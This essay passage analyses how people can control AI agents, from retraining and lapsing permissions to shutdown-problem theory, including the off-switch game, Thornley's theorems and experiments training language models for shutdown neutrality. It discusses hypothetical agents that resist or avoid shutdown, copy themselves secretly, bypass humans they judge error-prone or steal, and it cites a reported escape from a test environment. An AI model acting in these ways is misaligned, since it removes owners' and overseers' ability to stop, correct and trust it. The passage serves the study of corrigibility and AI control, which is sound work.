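The most far-reaching means is to change the agent itself. Developers can retrain a model, alter its standing instructions, add filters or change what it remembers. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) calls the provider's power over an AI companion "constitutive control". The provider determines how the companion responds, can change this without its consenting or resisting, and can end the companion. An employer, by contrast, can influence an employee's behavior and dismiss them, but can't rewrite their personality.

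In February 2023, Luka updated its companion app Replika to remove sexually explicit roleplay. Users described companions they had known for months as "cold" or "a different person". Character.AI's characters also changed during 2023 and 2024, when the company tightened its filters without notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, far too flattering. The company rolled back the update within days.

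Lange is concerned with what providers owe users, but these cases also show how much one party can change without using force. The provider sets the limits on the companion's replies, so it doesn't need to predict any particular one. It can still get the change wrong, as OpenAI did. A rollback may take days, and training a new model may take much longer.

This power usually belongs to the provider, and the person using the agent may not have it. The owner of the accountancy firm can edit her agent's instructions but probably can't retrain the model. Lange's argument applies only to systems that cannot resist their provider, and a provider can update only the copies it can reach.

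A user who can't change an agent may still be able to replace it. The owner of a bookkeeping firm, for example, could move her clients' accounts to another agent or to human bookkeepers. The move might take weeks, and the old agent might still be running somewhere afterward, but her clients would no longer depend on it.

### When the bookkeeping agent has its own money

The bookkeeping agent started with an account the firm had opened for it and copies that took over when a server failed. Suppose it now also has funds the firm can't reach, and has used them to rent more servers and start copies the owner doesn't know about. All six means of control would weaken, some much more than others.

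| Means | What survives | Whose physical power it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | They work on copies that receive them and still follow them | Nobody's |
| Supplies | The firm can't cut off the agent's own funds, but clients and banks can still refuse it access to clients' money | Banks and hosts, which control their own machines |
| Rewards and penalties | An offer of money matters less, though the agent now has funds to lose | Nobody's for a reward, a bank's for freezing funds |
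| Authority and norms | Banks, clients and tax offices can still recognise the owner's decisions, even if some copies don't | Nobody's for recognition, a bank's or host's for enforcement |
| Lapsing permissions | They work where an outsider checks the time limit, but a copy can run without its own check | The outsider that checks |
| Retraining and replacement | The provider can update only copies it can reach, but clients can still take their work elsewhere | The provider's for retraining, the clients' banks for shutting out the old agent |

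Even if there are many copies, the owner may still have power over them, depending on what the agent has copied. The program that carries out the work and the model that directs it often run on different servers, as Perez's list of places to halt an agent shows. If every copy of the program sends its requests to the same provider, that provider can change or cut off all the copies at once. If the agent has also copied the model, the provider cannot do this to the new copies.

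The agent's own money doesn't give it access to anyone else's. It can buy more computing, but it can't run a client's payroll from the client's account once the bank has withdrawn the agent's access. The owner may therefore be able to stop the agent's work for her clients long after she has lost the ability to shut it down.

Closing a server or freezing an account depends on someone having physical control of a machine. An owner who cannot physically reach her agent can still write to companies that control parts of it, such as a hosting company that can cut off a server in its own building. If the agent used only hosts that ignored her letters, she would lose this help, although clients' banks could still refuse its payments.

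### Whether force lies behind every means

A sceptic could say that all of these means ultimately depend on force. The bank can refuse a payment because locked doors and guards protect its computers, and the police would come if someone broke in. Civilians may rely on a norm of obedience, but a general who broke it could go to prison. On this view, functional means seem not to involve force only because nobody has tested them, and they would stop working for a party that couldn't use force.

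The sceptic is right that some of these controls depend on force. A host can't carry out a threat to close an agent's account if it can't cut off its own servers. But a bank can refuse an agent's payment without using force on the agent, and it has to defend its computers only if someone attacks them.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that authority is more than threats. Someone who hands over their money at gunpoint is forced to do it but has no obligation to, and nobody would blame them for running away if they could. By contrast, people who accept a rule use it as a reason for what they do, and they criticise others for breaking it even when no one will be punished.

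Hume observed that an emperor can use soldiers to frighten his subjects, but he can't personally frighten the soldiers, who are much stronger than he is. He could send other soldiers to do it, but those soldiers would have to obey him too. At some point people must obey for a reason other than being overpowered, so large-scale force depends on authority at least as much as the reverse.

The reply covers the people around AI agents, but it is less clear whether it extends to the agents themselves. A clerk at the bank will usually act on a valid instruction from the accountancy firm because that is the rule, without thinking about what the police might do. But the agent may follow the owner's orders only because training made it likely to, and its behaviour alone may not show whether it accepts her authority in anything like the way the clerk accepts the rule. The owner's immediate concern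 is how reliably it follows her orders when nobody can punish it.

### Whether ordinary means are enough

Lee thinks that familiar methods of managing people will mostly work for AI agents. He suggests letting agents do routine work while humans make the larger decisions, and not giving agents much power. Organisations already divide important decisions into proposal, review and execution. Programmers, for example, test a software change, ask a colleague to review it, and perhaps release it to one percent of users first. If it causes trouble, they can restore the old version.

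Competition could force firms to skip the review. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued in 2024 that companies and governments might have to cut back on checking AI decisions or lose out to rivals who did. Lee argues that speed is often less valuable than it seems. An agent might design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months or years, so a week spent reviewing the design would add little to the total time. Banks and hospitals already accept slower work in return for fewer serious mistakes.

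Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring much power. They don't want a human to approve every action, because the human would end up approving actions without really checking them, or a firm that required approval would lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer auditing, monitoring, limits on access, and designs that make actions reversible. When a task needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole system.

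This argument relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, and in particular that it won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the prediction fails, an agent could persuade the reviewers to approve actions they should block. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also acknowledge that an agent that escaped and copied itself might cause a catastrophe even if a minor firm had deployed it, and they treat this as a problem of misalignment.

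In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that people couldn't keep meaningful control of a superintelligence. He says such control requires people to be able to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. In his view, people trying to control a superintelligence would be up against something faster and more strategic than they are, and commercial competition would lead developers to delegate more and more to it. Even if its goals were perfectly good, he thinks the gap in speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless.

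Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, illustrates this last claim with the chief executive of a human company who experiences time at a fiftieth of the normal rate. An eight-hour working day would feel to her like less than ten minutes. If she slept for what felt like eight hours, nearly seventeen days would pass at the company. In his account, the staff mean well but can't wait for her, so they find bureaucratic ways to work around her and gradually transfer her power to themselves without anybody rebelling.

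The example shows why good intentions aren't enough, but the company's speed wouldn't weaken all six means equally. Her commands and penalties would arrive too late, and she couldn't read enough to review the company's work. A spending limit set in advance would still hold, and so would a permission that lapsed unless she renewed it. But a company that stopped every time she slept would be nearly useless, so the staff would have a good case for longer permissions and higher limits, and she might well agree to them. In that case, speed would weaken these two means by leading her to loosen them herself, much as it led Lee to stop approving individual commands.

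Complexity is harder to deal with. A slow executive could ask for a summary, but she couldn't check what the writer had left out without reading the rest. Lee expects decision-makers to insist on proposals that humans can understand. But a reader of his essay objects that people often defer to experts, and would defer more readily still if they kept hearing that the AI was superhuman. Another reader points out that isolating an agent fails if it can hack its way out, and that requiring approval fails if it can persuade the person approving. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that control can reduce the risk enough without alignment.

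Compulsory authorisations may slow a very capable agent proportionally more than they slow people, as *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues. If people need 100 days to work out a plan and 30 days to get it approved, approval takes up 23 percent of the total time. An agent that works out the plan in one day still has to wait 30 days, so approval takes up 97 percent. The paper notes an exception for purely digital settings with no independent physical gate, such as transferring money at machine speed or reconfiguring cloud servers with a password.

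That exception covers most of what the bookkeeping agent does, because a payroll run can clear within a minute, while Lee's factory takes months to build. The owner could slow the process, for example by asking the bank to hold large payments overnight or require approval from two people. This would work best if she did it before the agent had access to the accounts. It would also bring back the cost the agent was supposed to save, so she would probably hold only the payments where a mistake would do the most harm.

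In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. This counts somewhat against Lee, who had expected a year earlier that separate virtual machines would let users stop watching an agent's individual actions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the incident as an indication of loss of control. In the institute's exercises the year before, monitoring and response had lagged well behind what AI models could do. However, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it without any control over the agents.

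Lee and Aguirre are also partly talking about different systems. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, while Aguirre's argument is almost entirely about it. For agents of roughly today's abilities, ordinary means of control seem adequate when people apply them in advance and the work has a stage slow enough for someone to check it. Some work has no such stage. One of Lee's readers gives the example of a bodyguard, who can't wait for approval during an attack. Lee concedes in reply that combat is one of the harder cases. He expects armies to hand some tactical decisions to machines, with bad results, while generals keep the strategic ones.

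If AI systems become far more capable than the people checking them, the case for ordinary means of control becomes much weaker, because reviewers could no longer tell a good proposal from a bad one. Even then, Aguirre thinks developers might in theory achieve control if they used formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to meet their specifications, took extreme care, and expanded capabilities gradually. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of how they work now.

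## Agents designed to accept being stopped

A bank can refuse an agent's payment whatever the agent is trying to do, but an order to stop works only if the agent obeys it. Designers could therefore try to build agents that accept being stopped. Most of the theory on this uses simple mathematical models in which an agent compares what happens if it lets a human switch it off with what happens if it doesn't.

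### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without any fear of death, if being shut down would keep it from achieving its goal. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee does better if nobody switches it off on the way. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Theorists call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal because it helps with almost any other goal an agent might have.

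*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) finds this argument incomplete. An agent may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, staying on against those wishes helps with some goals but harms that one. Whether the agent resists depends on how much weight each goal has, which the argument does not establish. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that what most possible goals would favour is weak evidence of how an agent with particular goals will behave.

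The objections are good reasons not to treat resistance as inevitable. They are less reassuring to someone who has to rely on a particular agent, because nobody can yet inspect a trained model and determine what its goals are and how much each one counts.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI system "corrigible" if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this definition, and Thorstad lists Soares and colleagues' four conditions for corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct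 it as it changes.

Later work often concentrates on a narrower task, the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent must not try to cause the pressing because an agent that seeks shutdown is easy to design but not much use. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a design from 2016 in which every reward is negative except at shutdown, where it is zero. An agent built this way doesn't resist shutdown, but it tries to shut down immediately and does none of its work.

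### The off-switch game

An agent might let a human switch it off because it isn't sure that its plan is good. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide whether to let it act or switch it off.

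Suppose the robot thinks its planned action has a 70 percent chance of being worth +4 to the human and a 30 percent chance of being worth −6. Acting is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. Deferring is worth 1.8 more than acting because the human prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

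Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whichever kind of action it is. The robot then gets the +4 only when the human correctly allows it, and suffers the −6 when the human wrongly allows that:

0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 6 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e

This is more than 1.0 only while the human's error rate, e, is below about 39 percent. Above that rate, the robot estimates that not asking is better for the human.

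The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +4 gains nothing by deferring to a human, even a perfect one, and loses something if the human errs. So the robot is willing to be stopped only to the extent that it expects to learn from the human's decision. An agent that has studied the human it works for over many years may therefore have less reason to defer than a new one.

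The robot also has to estimate the human's error rate. If the human errs 10 percent of the time but the robot believes the rate is 45 percent, the robot will act rather than defer when it is 70 percent confident, although deferring would have been worth 2.34. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), deferring depends essentially on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the human's.

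Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuilt the game with a robot that learns what the human wants from the human's stated preferences. They proved that if the human is perfectly rational, the robot always stays under supervision. If the human has ordinary limits, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants. They conclude that designers should avoid models that produce a single best guess. But this uncertainty may not be enough. For example, a robot that is only 70 percent sure of what the human wants still bypasses a human it expects to be wrong 45 percent of the time.

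Deferring can also fail with a rational human if each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of a person who wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code will work. Sometimes the best policy for both is for the assistant not to defer. This is probably common with capable agents, since people use them partly because the agents have read things their users haven't. Better communication would help, but only as far as the person can understand what the agent reports.

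A more basic criticism is that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, but the robot in the off-switch game defers because it has the right goal, sensible beliefs about the human and a correct idea of what its actions do. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), by Ryan Carey, argues that a shutdown button should work even if the designers have made critical errors in any of these. Carey would prefer a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system, with code that engineers could rigorously check. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the designers specified its goals badly.

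Thorstad is more sympathetic to the approach, though he notes that Neth (2025) disputes it. Thorstad thinks an urgent request to stop is strong evidence that something terrible may happen otherwise, so an agent that cares about the outcome should take it into account. This is plausible if the agent does care, but Carey worries about an agent whose designers mistakenly thought it did.

### Learning without learning to avoid interruptions

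An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions without having any beliefs about its off switch. Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor, where finishing the job earns a reward of 10, or a longer route that earns 7. Half the time, a supervisor stops it in the corridor and sends it back, so it earns nothing. If the robot learns from both the interrupted and the completed trips, it comes to value the corridor at 5 and takes the longer route. The supervisor only wanted to interrupt some trips, but the interruptions taught the robot to avoid the place where it gets stopped.

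Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in 2016 under the name "safe interruptibility". The key, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* explains, is to treat the interruption as a change inside the agent, to what it does, and not as something that the environment does to it. Some learning methods already allow this. One of them, Q-learning, updates its estimate of a situation using the best action available there, even if the agent ended up doing something else:

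new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of best next action − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much it values later rewards. With γ = 1, the robot still values the corridor at 10 because finishing the job is still the best action there, so it keeps using the corridor. A related method, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually took, which produces the estimate of 5. Orseau and Armstrong proposed a modified SARSA that avoids this.

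Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. It assumes that the supervisor can interrupt the agent, and the robot in the corridor example has no way to prevent an interruption.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks how far the difficulty extends beyond particular designs. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He proves three theorems about agents whose preferences satisfy some conditions that seem ordinary.

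| Theorem | Conditions on the agent | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| First | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. It prefers a better chance of what it prefers, and doesn't mind shifts of probability between things it likes equally. It thinks at least one step ahead. It doesn't mind having tried to manipulate the button. | If it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it tries to prevent the pressing. If it prefers what happens when someone presses the button, it tries to cause the pressing. |
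| Second | Its preferences don't depend on what else is available, are transitive, and are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or likes them exactly equally. | If it lacks a preference between two options, any improvement to one of them makes it prefer that one. |
| Third | It meets the conditions of the Second Theorem, treats two runs as equal if they match in their results at every step and in when shutdown comes, and is patient enough to give up something now for more later. | It will sometimes accept worse results early on to prevent or cause a later shutdown. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. |

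Thornley illustrates the Second Theorem with an agent that discovers facts. The agent may run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. For any given length of run, it prefers more facts to fewer, so each short run can tie with at most one long run, and there are at most six ties. The preferences that make the agent good at finding facts therefore also make it prefer one length of run to the other in at least 30 pairs, and in those cases, by the First Theorem, it will try to influence the shutdown button if it can.

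The First Theorem assumes that the agent can interfere with the button without giving anything up. The Third Theorem makes it less likely that having to give something up would deter the agent in practice. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. A less patient agent would give up less, but it would also be worse at any work that takes time to produce results.

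To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, designers must therefore ensure that it breaks at least one of the conditions. They could train it to dislike interfering, but Thornley thinks this can be only part of the answer, because nobody could tell whether the agent had learned to dislike interfering in general or only by the methods it met in training. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the stakes were high.

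Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which will eat something disgusting on a walk but drop it when told to. The dog wants to eat it until its owner objects, and then prefers not to. The First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop gives the agent new evidence that carrying on is dangerous, and carrying on would now also mean disobeying. An agent that cares about human wishes would mind disobeying, so it would violate the condition that it not mind manipulation. Thorstad grants that agents won't always do what people want, but he thinks this is far from showing that an agent would care so little as to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

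Thorstad's and Thornley's arguments are compatible. Thorstad shows that the theorems don't predict that agents will resist being stopped, because they may not apply to an agent with moderately decent goals. Thornley is looking for a way to make agents accept being stopped even if training has given them the wrong goals. This matters particularly to a principal who can't stop an agent by force, because an agent with the wrong goals is the least likely to stop when asked.

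### An agent that is neutral about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes giving up completeness. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley wants agents to treat runs of different lengths this way. Such an agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but no improvement to a run, however large, gives it a preference between a short run and a long one. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

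Thornley uses "preference" to mean only what the agent reliably chooses. An agent lacks a preference between two options if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Together with some further conditions, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) implies what Thornley calls neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to change its chances of running for a shorter or longer time.

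He gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can either let humans shut it down or give up one paperclip to resist.

| Choice | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its choices separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows it. The main attraction of the proposal is that the agent does this even though no designer would have wanted its goal. The off-switch game needs a robot that aims at what is good for the human, while this agent's goal has nothing to do with humans.

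The guarantee applies only when resisting shutdown would take resources, such as time, energy or computing power, that the agent could use for its goals. Thornley expects this to be true nearly always. But an agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient place. Nobody could then reach the button, even though the agent wasn't trying to prevent shutdown. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

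Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance. Honest work earns $1 now and will almost certainly leave the agent running to earn another $100. Stealing earns $2 now, but 99 times in 100 the agent is shut down early, before it can earn the $100. On average, working brings in $100 and stealing $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether the run is short or long. Thornley replies that people could then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid crime. That may satisfy a developer, but the owner of the accountancy firm can't retrain her agent and could only stop it after the theft.

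Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful even when they behave well, since a longer run is often better for everyone. In his example, an agent can press a button to keep going and collect more coins. An agent trained for POST presses it only about half the time, however many coins it could collect. Thornley's partial answer is that outside training, nearly every choice leaves some chance of every run length, so the agent will compare results for each length instead of choosing at random. It can still make long-term investments, but it will never give up anything to stay running, however much good it could do with the extra time. Some loss of this kind seems unavoidable, because the proposal removes the agent's willingness to sacrifice anything for more time.

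### Training for neutrality

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports experiments that train agents for POST. The method reduces an agent's reward each time the agent repeats a run length. The agent plays 32 rounds that look identical to it, so it can't tell which lengths it has already chosen. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible within that length.

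The researchers first tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid, where a button delays shutdown. On new grids, the trained agents collected a larger share of the coins available in the run length they chose than ordinary agents did, by 11 or 18 percent depending on the learning method. This measure doesn't address Thorstad's objection, since it doesn't count coins that only a longer run would have reached.

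The researchers then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about runs of different lengths. They tested the models on 500 questions of a kind left out of the training, in which a model could give up some of its score to make a later shutdown more likely. On average, Qwen's probability of choosing to do so was 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, giving up score for a later shutdown was the most likely answer on more than half the questions. After training, it was the most likely answer on about 1 percent of them for Qwen and on none for Llama.

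The models had therefore learned something more general than the answers to their training questions, as Thornley's theory predicted. But neutrality means never giving something up to influence shutdown, and 0.30 is far from meeting that standard. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even where neutrality would have allowed it. Answering a question about a score is also much easier than accepting a stop halfway through real work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) comes closer to real work by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents performing tasks, but it measures compliance and doesn't train for it.

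It is also uncertain what happens if a neutral agent creates other agents. Exact copies would be neutral too. But a reply in the discussion of the experiments concedes that POST by itself doesn't guarantee that the agent won't create helpers, because it would do so if that looked useful enough for every length of run. The reply adds that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

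### Putting the stop command first

Designers could instead make obeying a stop command part of the agent's goal. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for obeying and further points for its task. If disobeying lets it finish a task worth 101 points, it scores higher by disobeying. Raising the bonus to 1,000 doesn't prevent this if the task is worth more than 1,000. When the bonus applies also matters, because an agent that gets 1,000 points whenever it is off has an incentive to be off.

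Benavoli and colleagues deal with both difficulties. In their model, being off is better if the human tells the robot to shut down, and being on is better if the human tells it to stay on. They then give the instruction lexical priority. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the stop command and considers the task only if they tie, so no task can be valuable enough to justify evading a stop.

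This kind of priority gives up the Archimedean property, the rule that enough of a small quantity eventually exceeds any larger one. Benavoli and colleagues note that many ethical theories include such priorities. They also suggest that a developer's standing instructions could take the same priority over a user's requests. But they acknowledge that such a rule would be hard for a robot to learn from examples of people's preferences.

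A robot that gives absolute priority to obeying stop commands will never start work if any work at all creates a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a command. Designers could instead apply the rule only after a command arrives. The robot could then work normally, but the rule would not discourage it from making sure it never receives one.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) similarly proposes giving the agent duties it may not break, instead of having it maximise expected value. Nobody then has to weigh the value of shutdown against the value of carrying on. The agent still has an incentive to look for loopholes, so its designers have to state the duties precisely and train the agent well to follow them. Thornley saw much the same difficulty in training an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button.

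### Obeying a stop and completing it

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), separate an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. In their model, the agent first does something that may affect the human. The human then gives or withholds a shutdown instruction, the agent decides whether to obey, and the system either shuts down or doesn't. Shutdown includes any subagents the system has set to work. The agent solves this shutdown problem if the human's average utility is at least zero.

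Shutdown instructability is a version of corrigibility that requires an agent to follow a human's shutdown instruction without improperly influencing the human's decision. It prevents harm to the human on average, provided that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would cause harm and that shutting down is itself harmless.

In the off-switch example, an agent that always obeys is worth 2.8 − 4.6e to the human, where e is the human's error rate. This value stays above zero until the error rate reaches about 61 percent, whereas the robot in the off-switch game stops deferring at an error rate of 39 percent. If the human errs 45 percent of the time, the obedient agent is worth 0.73, while the robot acts by itself and is worth 1.0. The human gives up 0.27 on average, and in return the agent's obedience doesn't depend on its estimate of the human's judgement.

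Most of the other guarantees assume that a stop works. In the off-switch game, switching the robot off ends the game with a value of 0. In Thornley's theorems, pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately. Safe interruptibility assumes that the interruption takes effect, and lexical priority governs the robot's choices but doesn't ensure that they succeed. Carey and Everitt's model does allow for the possibility that an agent obeys and the system still doesn't shut down.

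The bookkeeping agent could easily stop only in part, as in the partial halts that Perez lists. One copy might accept the owner's order and halt while others, which never received it, kept paying invoices. The owner therefore needs the agent to halt, pass the order to its copies, cancel whatever it can and tell her what it can't. An agent disposed to do this could complete a stop that she couldn't carry out herself, since it may be the only party able to locate all the copies.

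Stopping an agent may also do harm, such as leaving employees unpaid. If switching off in the off-switch game has a payoff of −2 instead of 0, deferring to a human who never errs is worth 2.2. The robot then defers only if the human errs less than about 22 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent before. The harder it is to stop an agent of this kind safely, the less reason it has to let anyone stop it. Preparing a fallback, such as a second way to pay the wages, reduces the harm from stopping and so gives the agent more reason to defer.

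## Whether control that depends on the agent's obedience is still control

Suppose the bookkeeping agent has stopped every time its owner told it to. She still couldn't halt it by force if one day it carried on. A sceptic might say that she has never controlled it, and argue as follows:

1. To control an agent is to be able to direct it whether or not it agrees.
2. An agent that nobody can physically stop will stop only if it is disposed to comply.
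3. Whatever depends on an agent's disposition is at the agent's discretion.
4. So people trust such an agent and do not control it.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under a certain condition, as glass tends to break when hit. All designs for agents that accept being stopped work by giving the agent such a disposition. If the sceptic is right that control which depends on the agent's obedience is not control, even a perfect design would produce an agent that people could trust but not control.

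### Agreeing with an order and agreeing to obey it

In step 1, "agrees" could mean that the agent thinks the order is right or only that it is willing to obey. A soldier may think an order is foolish and carry it out anyway. The political philosopher Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, mentions judges who pass a sentence reluctantly because, they say, the law leaves them no choice. They could lose their position if they refused. The legislature controls what these judges do without overpowering them or persuading them that the sentence is right.

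If step 1 is about whether the agent agrees with its orders, an agent disposed to comply can satisfy it, because it would stop even when it judged it better to carry on. The sceptic therefore needs step 1 to mean that a controller can direct an agent whether or not it is willing to obey. But by that standard nobody controls an army or a civil service, since neither would work if enough of its members refused orders. Even a driver would have trouble meeting the standard, since she controls her car only because its brakes tend to grip when she presses the pedal.

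The sceptic could answer that judges and soldiers have something to lose, whereas an AI agent may not. If so, penalties would be less effective at securing an agent's obedience. But this doesn't rule out that obedience could amount to control if a designer secured it firmly enough.

Step 2 needs only a small correction. An agent could stop because it ran out of money, or because someone paid it to. But an agent that has what it needs to keep running will stop only if it responds in some way to what people do. That is close enough to step 2 for the sceptic's argument, which therefore depends mostly on step 3.

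### Dispositions that an agent cannot revise

A person's behavior can depend entirely on her disposition without being something she chooses. For example, someone who sees a word in her own language can't help reading it. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) gives the example of a person who is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun. We wouldn't say that this person had merely chosen not to want it, or that being unable to want it made them less of an agent.

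Some agents have no discretion over people. Pettit describes a household robot that scans a room and puts the furniture back in order every evening. It counts as an agent because it represents its surroundings and acts for a goal. But to interfere at will in someone's choices, an agent has to know what a choice is, recognise the person's options, and be able to decide whether to interfere. The robot can do none of this. Language-model agents are harder to classify, because they can describe a user's options and produce reasons for and against following an instruction.

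Step 3 is therefore false as a general claim, but the sceptic can restrict it to agents that can reconsider. Such an agent might be disposed to obey but fail to do so on one occasion, or it might reason its way out of the disposition. It might also alter itself, or build a successor that lacks the disposition.

Pettit discusses the human version of this problem. A ruler who treats people well because he wants history to remember him kindly may stop when he no longer cares about his reputation. A virtuous ruler would treat them well even when it was inconvenient, but Pettit thinks they would still depend on his will, because power could corrupt him or he could give in to weakness on a particular day. This criticism would no longer hold if the ruler could never lose his virtue or act against it, but Pettit calls that supposition fantastical.

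A disposition to obey that can never be lost may be less fantastical in a machine than in a person. As Luck points out, Pettit wrote in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of state he recommends. But developers can't yet show that training has given an agent such a disposition. An owner's control over a particular agent depends on which circumstances would end its compliance and how likely it is to meet them. She has a good deal of control if only years of deliberate retraining would end it, but very little if an email from a client could.

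The sceptic's reply is stronger when an agent has many copies. An army can tolerate soldiers who are able to change their minds partly because they rarely all do so at once. If each of 100 soldiers independently has a 1 in 20 chance of refusing an order, five will refuse on average, and the chance that most of the 100 will refuse is negligible. If 100 copies of one agent each have the same chance of refusing, the average is also five. But the copies run the same model, so whatever leads one to refuse may lead all of them to refuse. At worst, there is a 1 in 20 chance that every copy refuses.

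### An agent that stops because it was told to

Several other relationships look like control until something goes wrong. The most important is alignment, where an agent's goals or judgement match those of the person it works for.

Suppose the owners of two firms each notice some odd payments and tell their agents to halt the payroll. One agent stops because the owner told it to. The other stops because it examines the payments and finds them suspicious. A month later, the police ask both owners to freeze all payments and not to say why. The owners tell their agents to stop, but the accounts look normal. The agent that follows orders stops again, while the one that stops only when it agrees pays the wages.

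Both agents stopped in the first month, but only one owner had control, because the other's agent just happened to share her judgement. Such an agent can be very useful. If the call from the police had been a hoax, the agent that paid the wages would have done better. But alignment doesn't help the owner stop the agent when they disagree, which is when she most needs to be able to stop it.

An agent could also disagree with a particular order but accept that the owner is entitled to give it. The agent would then stop because she told it to, even though it had a reason for obeying, like the bank clerk who follows a rule. The robot in the off-switch game is closer to an agent that stops when it agrees, because it defers only while it expects the human's decision to be better than its own.

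Trusting an agent is different from controlling it. One owner might hand the payroll to her agent and not look at the accounts until the end of the year, while another reads them every evening and has her agent reverse any mistakes. Both owners trust their agents, and the wages may be correct at both firms, but only the second owner can correct mistakes during the year.

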